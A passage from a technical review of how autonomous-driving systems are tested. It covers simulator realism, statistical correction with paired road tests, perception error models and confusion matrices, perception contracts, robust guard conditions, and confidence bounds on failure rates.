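On the course with the bend, the simulator produced only false alarms for the end-to-end system and missed every failure of the modular one. A developer who had checked the simulator with only one system would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

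To find the cause, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles. It then completed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality, so its failures came from perception. The simulated car moved differently from the real one, for example travelling 30% farther at the same throttle, but this evidently mattered less. Mixed reality matched the real number of failures on every course. The evidence is thin because each setting had at most eight runs and the tests used a model car on tracks a few metres across.

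Mixed reality still needs a real car and a track, so more realistic simulated images would be cheaper if they worked as well. Cao and colleagues generate theirs from real recordings with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs. When they replaced real images with artificial ones, a planner's perception got clearly worse (its overlap with the true layout of the scene fell from 46.0% to 37.6%), but its driving score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. Moving the car off its recorded path then lowered the score to 44.2, with almost no further loss in perception. Unfamiliar positions therefore lowered the driving score far more than artificial images did. *Cam2Sim* (2026) applies the same technique in a closed loop and reports paths closer to the real car's than with standard rendering, but from only three runs per setting. Both results are averages, and a falsifier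 may well find rare images for which they don't hold.

Another remedy is to accept that the simulator is wrong and correct for it. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs events from road tests with simulations of the same events and uses a standard statistical method, control variates. In its simplest form, the estimate is

real average + β × (average of all simulations − average of the paired simulations)

where β is a constant fitted to the pairs. If the simulator is too optimistic by the same amount everywhere, the error is in both simulated averages and cancels. The benefit depends on how closely the paired results agree. In one of the paper's tests, on junction scenes from nuPlan, the squared correlation was 0.57. At best, this lowers the variance to 43%, as if the tester had 2.3 times as many of the expensive tests. The road tests measured everyday quantities, such as the distance to the nearest road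 user. Crashes are harder, because a set of real drives without any leaves nothing to compare the simulated ones with.

### Other planners, other traffic and missing errors

A failure may also be specific to the version of the software that was tested. Schreier and colleagues used a single planner and warn that other planners may depend on different details of the detections. *iPad* (2025) compares 20 stages of training for each of two variants of a driving model. The stages with better collision scores on recordings tended to do worse in Bench2Drive, so a developer who used that score to choose between versions of the same model would have tended to choose the wrong ones. Testers can store every counterexample and rerun it after each update. This reveals whether the old failure is gone, but not whether the update has created a new one, so they also have to repeat the search.

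*iPad* suggests that the reversal may occur because recorded traffic doesn't react. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sharp cut-in, which looks safe if the vehicle behind follows its recorded path, but a real driver might brake hard or swerve. Recorded traffic can also cause false alarms, as when a vehicle rear-ends a car that has braked, although a real driver would have slowed down. Cao and colleagues therefore use the Intelligent Driver Model to make other vehicles keep their distance, while pedestrians still follow their recorded paths. They don't include the traffic model among the design choices they compare, so it's unclear whether it caused the rise in correlation from 0.83 to 0.89.

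Innes and Ramamoorthy's perception error model leaves out glare, and an omission like this can make a model greatly underestimate the probability of repeated misses. Suppose glare is present 10% of the time, and a detector misses the car ahead in 10% of frames with glare and in no others. Its overall miss rate is 1%, so a model without glare puts the probability of five misses in a row at 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. The true probability is 0.1 × 0.1⁵, or 10⁻⁶, which is 10,000 times as high.

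The remedy is to add variables that help explain the errors. In *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, Badithela measured the PointPillars detector's errors on nuScenes in 10-metre bands. By these counts, it detected 60% to 66% of pedestrians in every band up to 40 metres, so distance explains little within that range. Phantom detections are harder to include because there is no real object to attach them to. Badithela sets aside detections where annotators marked nothing, assuming that good annotation leaves few of them. This omission could be serious, because phantoms roughly doubled the odds of a collision in junction simulations by Nascimento and colleagues.

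### From a confusion matrix to a probability

Badithela uses these measurements to calculate how likely the whole car is to meet a requirement. The starting point is a confusion matrix, a table of true classes against reported ones. For PointPillars, the counts over all distances give these shares:

| Reported as | True pedestrian | True obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 63% | 1% |
| obstacle | 3% | 76% |
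| nothing | 34% | 23% |

In the thesis's example, a car approaches a crosswalk on a road divided into cells. If a pedestrian is waiting, it must stop in the last cell before the crosswalk. Otherwise it must not stop. The car's state consists of its cell and its speed, and the controller chooses the next state from the current one and the detector's report. If x is the true class and M(y, x) the probability that the detector reports y, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

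Pr(s, s′) = sum of M(y, x) over all reports y that make the controller go from s to s′

These probabilities define a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Standard software then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that meet the requirement.

In a version small enough to work out by hand, the car has a maximum speed of two cells per step and can change its speed by one at each step. It is travelling at two cells per step, three cells from where it should stop.

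1. It moves two cells whatever the detector reports, because it still has room to slow down.
2. If the detector reports a pedestrian, the car slows to one cell per step and reaches the stopping cell. Otherwise it drives past.
3. If the detector reports a pedestrian again, the car stops. Otherwise it drives on.

The first report makes no difference, but the car needs a correct report in both of the other steps to stop for a pedestrian. With PointPillars, the probability that it stops is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%.

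### Why higher recall need not mean more safety

Developers often try to detect as many pedestrians as possible, even if this causes more false detections. Badithela argues that this is not always the best way to meet the requirement, because false detections make the car stop more often when nobody is waiting. The next table applies the small example to one detector with two confidence thresholds. The detection rates are invented, and a pedestrian is waiting in 100 of 1,000 approaches.

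| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a pedestrian who is there (recall) | 80% | 90% |
| Reports a pedestrian who is not there | 10% | 40% |
| Stops when it should | 64% | 81% |
| Drives on when it should | 99% | 84% |
| Missed stops in 1,000 approaches | 36 | 19 |
| Needless stops in 1,000 approaches | 9 | 144 |

The lower threshold raises the number of violations from 45 to 163, but it nearly halves the missed stops. Which setting is safer depends on how severe each kind of violation is. If a missed stop counts eight times as much as a needless one, the two settings are almost equal, and with any higher weight the lower threshold is better. A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, but a missed one can kill a pedestrian, so most people would probably choose a weight much higher than eight. Recall alone isn't enough to determine which setting is safer, and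 neither is the probability of meeting the requirement, which treats both violations as equally bad.

The calculation also assumes that successive reports are independent, and it includes no tracker. If every report repeated the one before, the car with the higher threshold would stop for 80% of pedestrians instead of 64%, but it would make 90 needless stops instead of 9. Ignoring dependence between reports can therefore make a car look either better or worse than it is.

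A planner often only needs to know whether there is any pedestrian in an area, not how many. Badithela therefore also builds matrices for statements such as "there is a pedestrian". Within 10 metres, PointPillars detected 64% of individual pedestrians. When the ring around the car was treated as one area and contained pedestrians but no obstacles, PointPillars reported this correctly 72% of the time. That figure overstates performance, because detecting a pedestrian behind the car counts as correct even if one in front is missed. When the ring was divided into segments about as wide as a car, the figure fell to 65%.

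The resulting probabilities of meeting the requirement are far below the 0.999999 or more that such systems often need. Badithela attributes this partly to using a single sensor without tracking. The method also assumes that only the car moves and that it knows exactly where each detected object is.

### Perception contracts

The same calculation can run backwards, from a requirement on the car to a requirement on the detector. Badithela and colleagues express this as a contract, which states what a component may assume and what it must then guarantee. In their example, the car must stop for a pedestrian at distance d, between 1 and 10 units, with a probability of at least

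0.99 × (1 − 0.1d)

By simulating many combinations of errors, they find that the controller stops with a probability of at least 1.58 × TP − 0.622, where TP is the share of pedestrians that the detector finds, provided TP is at least 0.6. Combining the two gives the contract for the detector:

TP ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d, and at least 0.6

The detector must find about 96% of pedestrians at a distance of 1 unit and about 70% at 5 units. PointPillars finds 64%, so it would meet the contract only at distances of about 6 units or more, where the car has to stop less than 40% of the time. The example illustrates the method and is not a sensible specification for a car.

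Contracts make updates easier because a team that replaces the detector but keeps the controller only has to check the new detector against its contract. However, the controller's guarantee comes from sampled cases, so it is an estimate and not a proof. A contract based on a detection rate also ignores the order of the errors, so a limit on consecutive misses would suit the braking car better.

### Decisions that are more reliable than the detector

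*Safer Than Perception* (Fränzle and Hein, 2024) changes the decision rule instead of the detector. Before a risky manoeuvre, a car checks a guard condition, a logical formula about what occupies each cell of a grid around it. For example, it may move into the oncoming lane only if something blocks its own lane and the oncoming lane is clear. In their simplified version, the condition that the oncoming lane is clear alone combines 635 separate checks for pedestrians, cars and motorcycles. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of reporting something that isn't there, these false detections would block the manoeuvre 47% of the time.

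Fränzle and Hein use facts about the world to rewrite such conditions so that they mean the same when perception is perfect but are less sensitive to errors. Suppose every real obstacle fills all five cells across the lane. "At least one cell is occupied" and "at least two cells are occupied" are then equivalent in reality, but an imperfect detector may report exactly one occupied cell, which satisfies only the first condition. The table assumes that the detector misses an occupied cell 10% of the time and reports an empty one as occupied 1% of the time, independently for each cell.

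| Occupied cells needed | Misses a real obstacle | Reports an obstacle in an empty lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.001% | 4.9% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.001% |

With two cells, both error rates are far below those of the detector. Fränzle and Hein present an algorithm that chooses the version that makes the manoeuvre available as often as possible while keeping the rate at which the car wrongly starts it below a limit that society accepts.

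The gain depends on errors being independent across cells. If low sun hides the whole obstacle 1% of the time, no version of the condition can miss it less often than that. A tester could check a rewritten condition by searching for errors that affect all its cells at once.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure may have missed one, as the language model of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues did with the steam condenser. To interpret such a result, a tester needs to know how often the method finds failures that exist, for example from trials on similar systems with known faults. Suppose the probability that a failure exists is 50% before the search. Finding none lowers it to 9% if the method finds existing failures 90% of the time, but only to 33% if it finds them half the time.

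Proving that no failure exists requires a limit on how quickly robustness can change between tested points. In the braking example with 12 missed frames, robustness is the starting distance minus 0.6 times the speed minus 2. Suppose a tester tries every whole metre from 20 to 25 and every whole metre per second from 15 to 25, which takes 66 runs. Every untested combination is within half a metre and half a metre per second of a tested one, so its robustness can be at most 0.8 lower. The lowest tested value is 3.0, so no combination in this range causes a violation. With ten inputs and 11 values for each, the same proof would take 26 billion runs. It would also fail wherever robustness jumps, such as when a tiny change in an image makes the detector lose the car ahead.

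A statement about probability is easier to get, but it requires random runs. If N runs drawn as they would occur in traffic contain no violation, the probability of a violation per run is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. A falsifier chooses its runs deliberately, so runs without violations don't support this limit. Human drivers travel well over a million kilometres between accidents with injuries, according to Fränzle and Hein. Showing with 95% confidence that a system matches that figure would therefore take more than three million kilometres without such an accident. Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 review puts the distance for deaths at hundreds of millions of kilometres.

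Simulation can supply the distance, but the result then applies only to the simulator. To extend it to the road, a tester can use the fact that

P(failure on the road) ≤ P(failure in simulation) + P(failure on the road but pass in simulation)

Ten thousand random simulations without a failure limit the first term to 0.03%. Only pairs of real and simulated runs of the same situations can limit the second term, the rate of false confidence. If 3,000 such pairs contained no case of false confidence, that rate would be below 0.1%, which would limit the total to 0.13%. Running a million simulations instead of ten thousand would lower this limit only to about 0.1%, so a tester would gain more from additional pairs.

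The 2026 review recommends creating public collections of such pairs, with counts of all four combinations of pass and fail, and reporting routine situations separately from those close to the pass/fail boundary. For a car that stops just short of the one ahead, a small difference in timing between the simulator and the road is enough to reverse the result.
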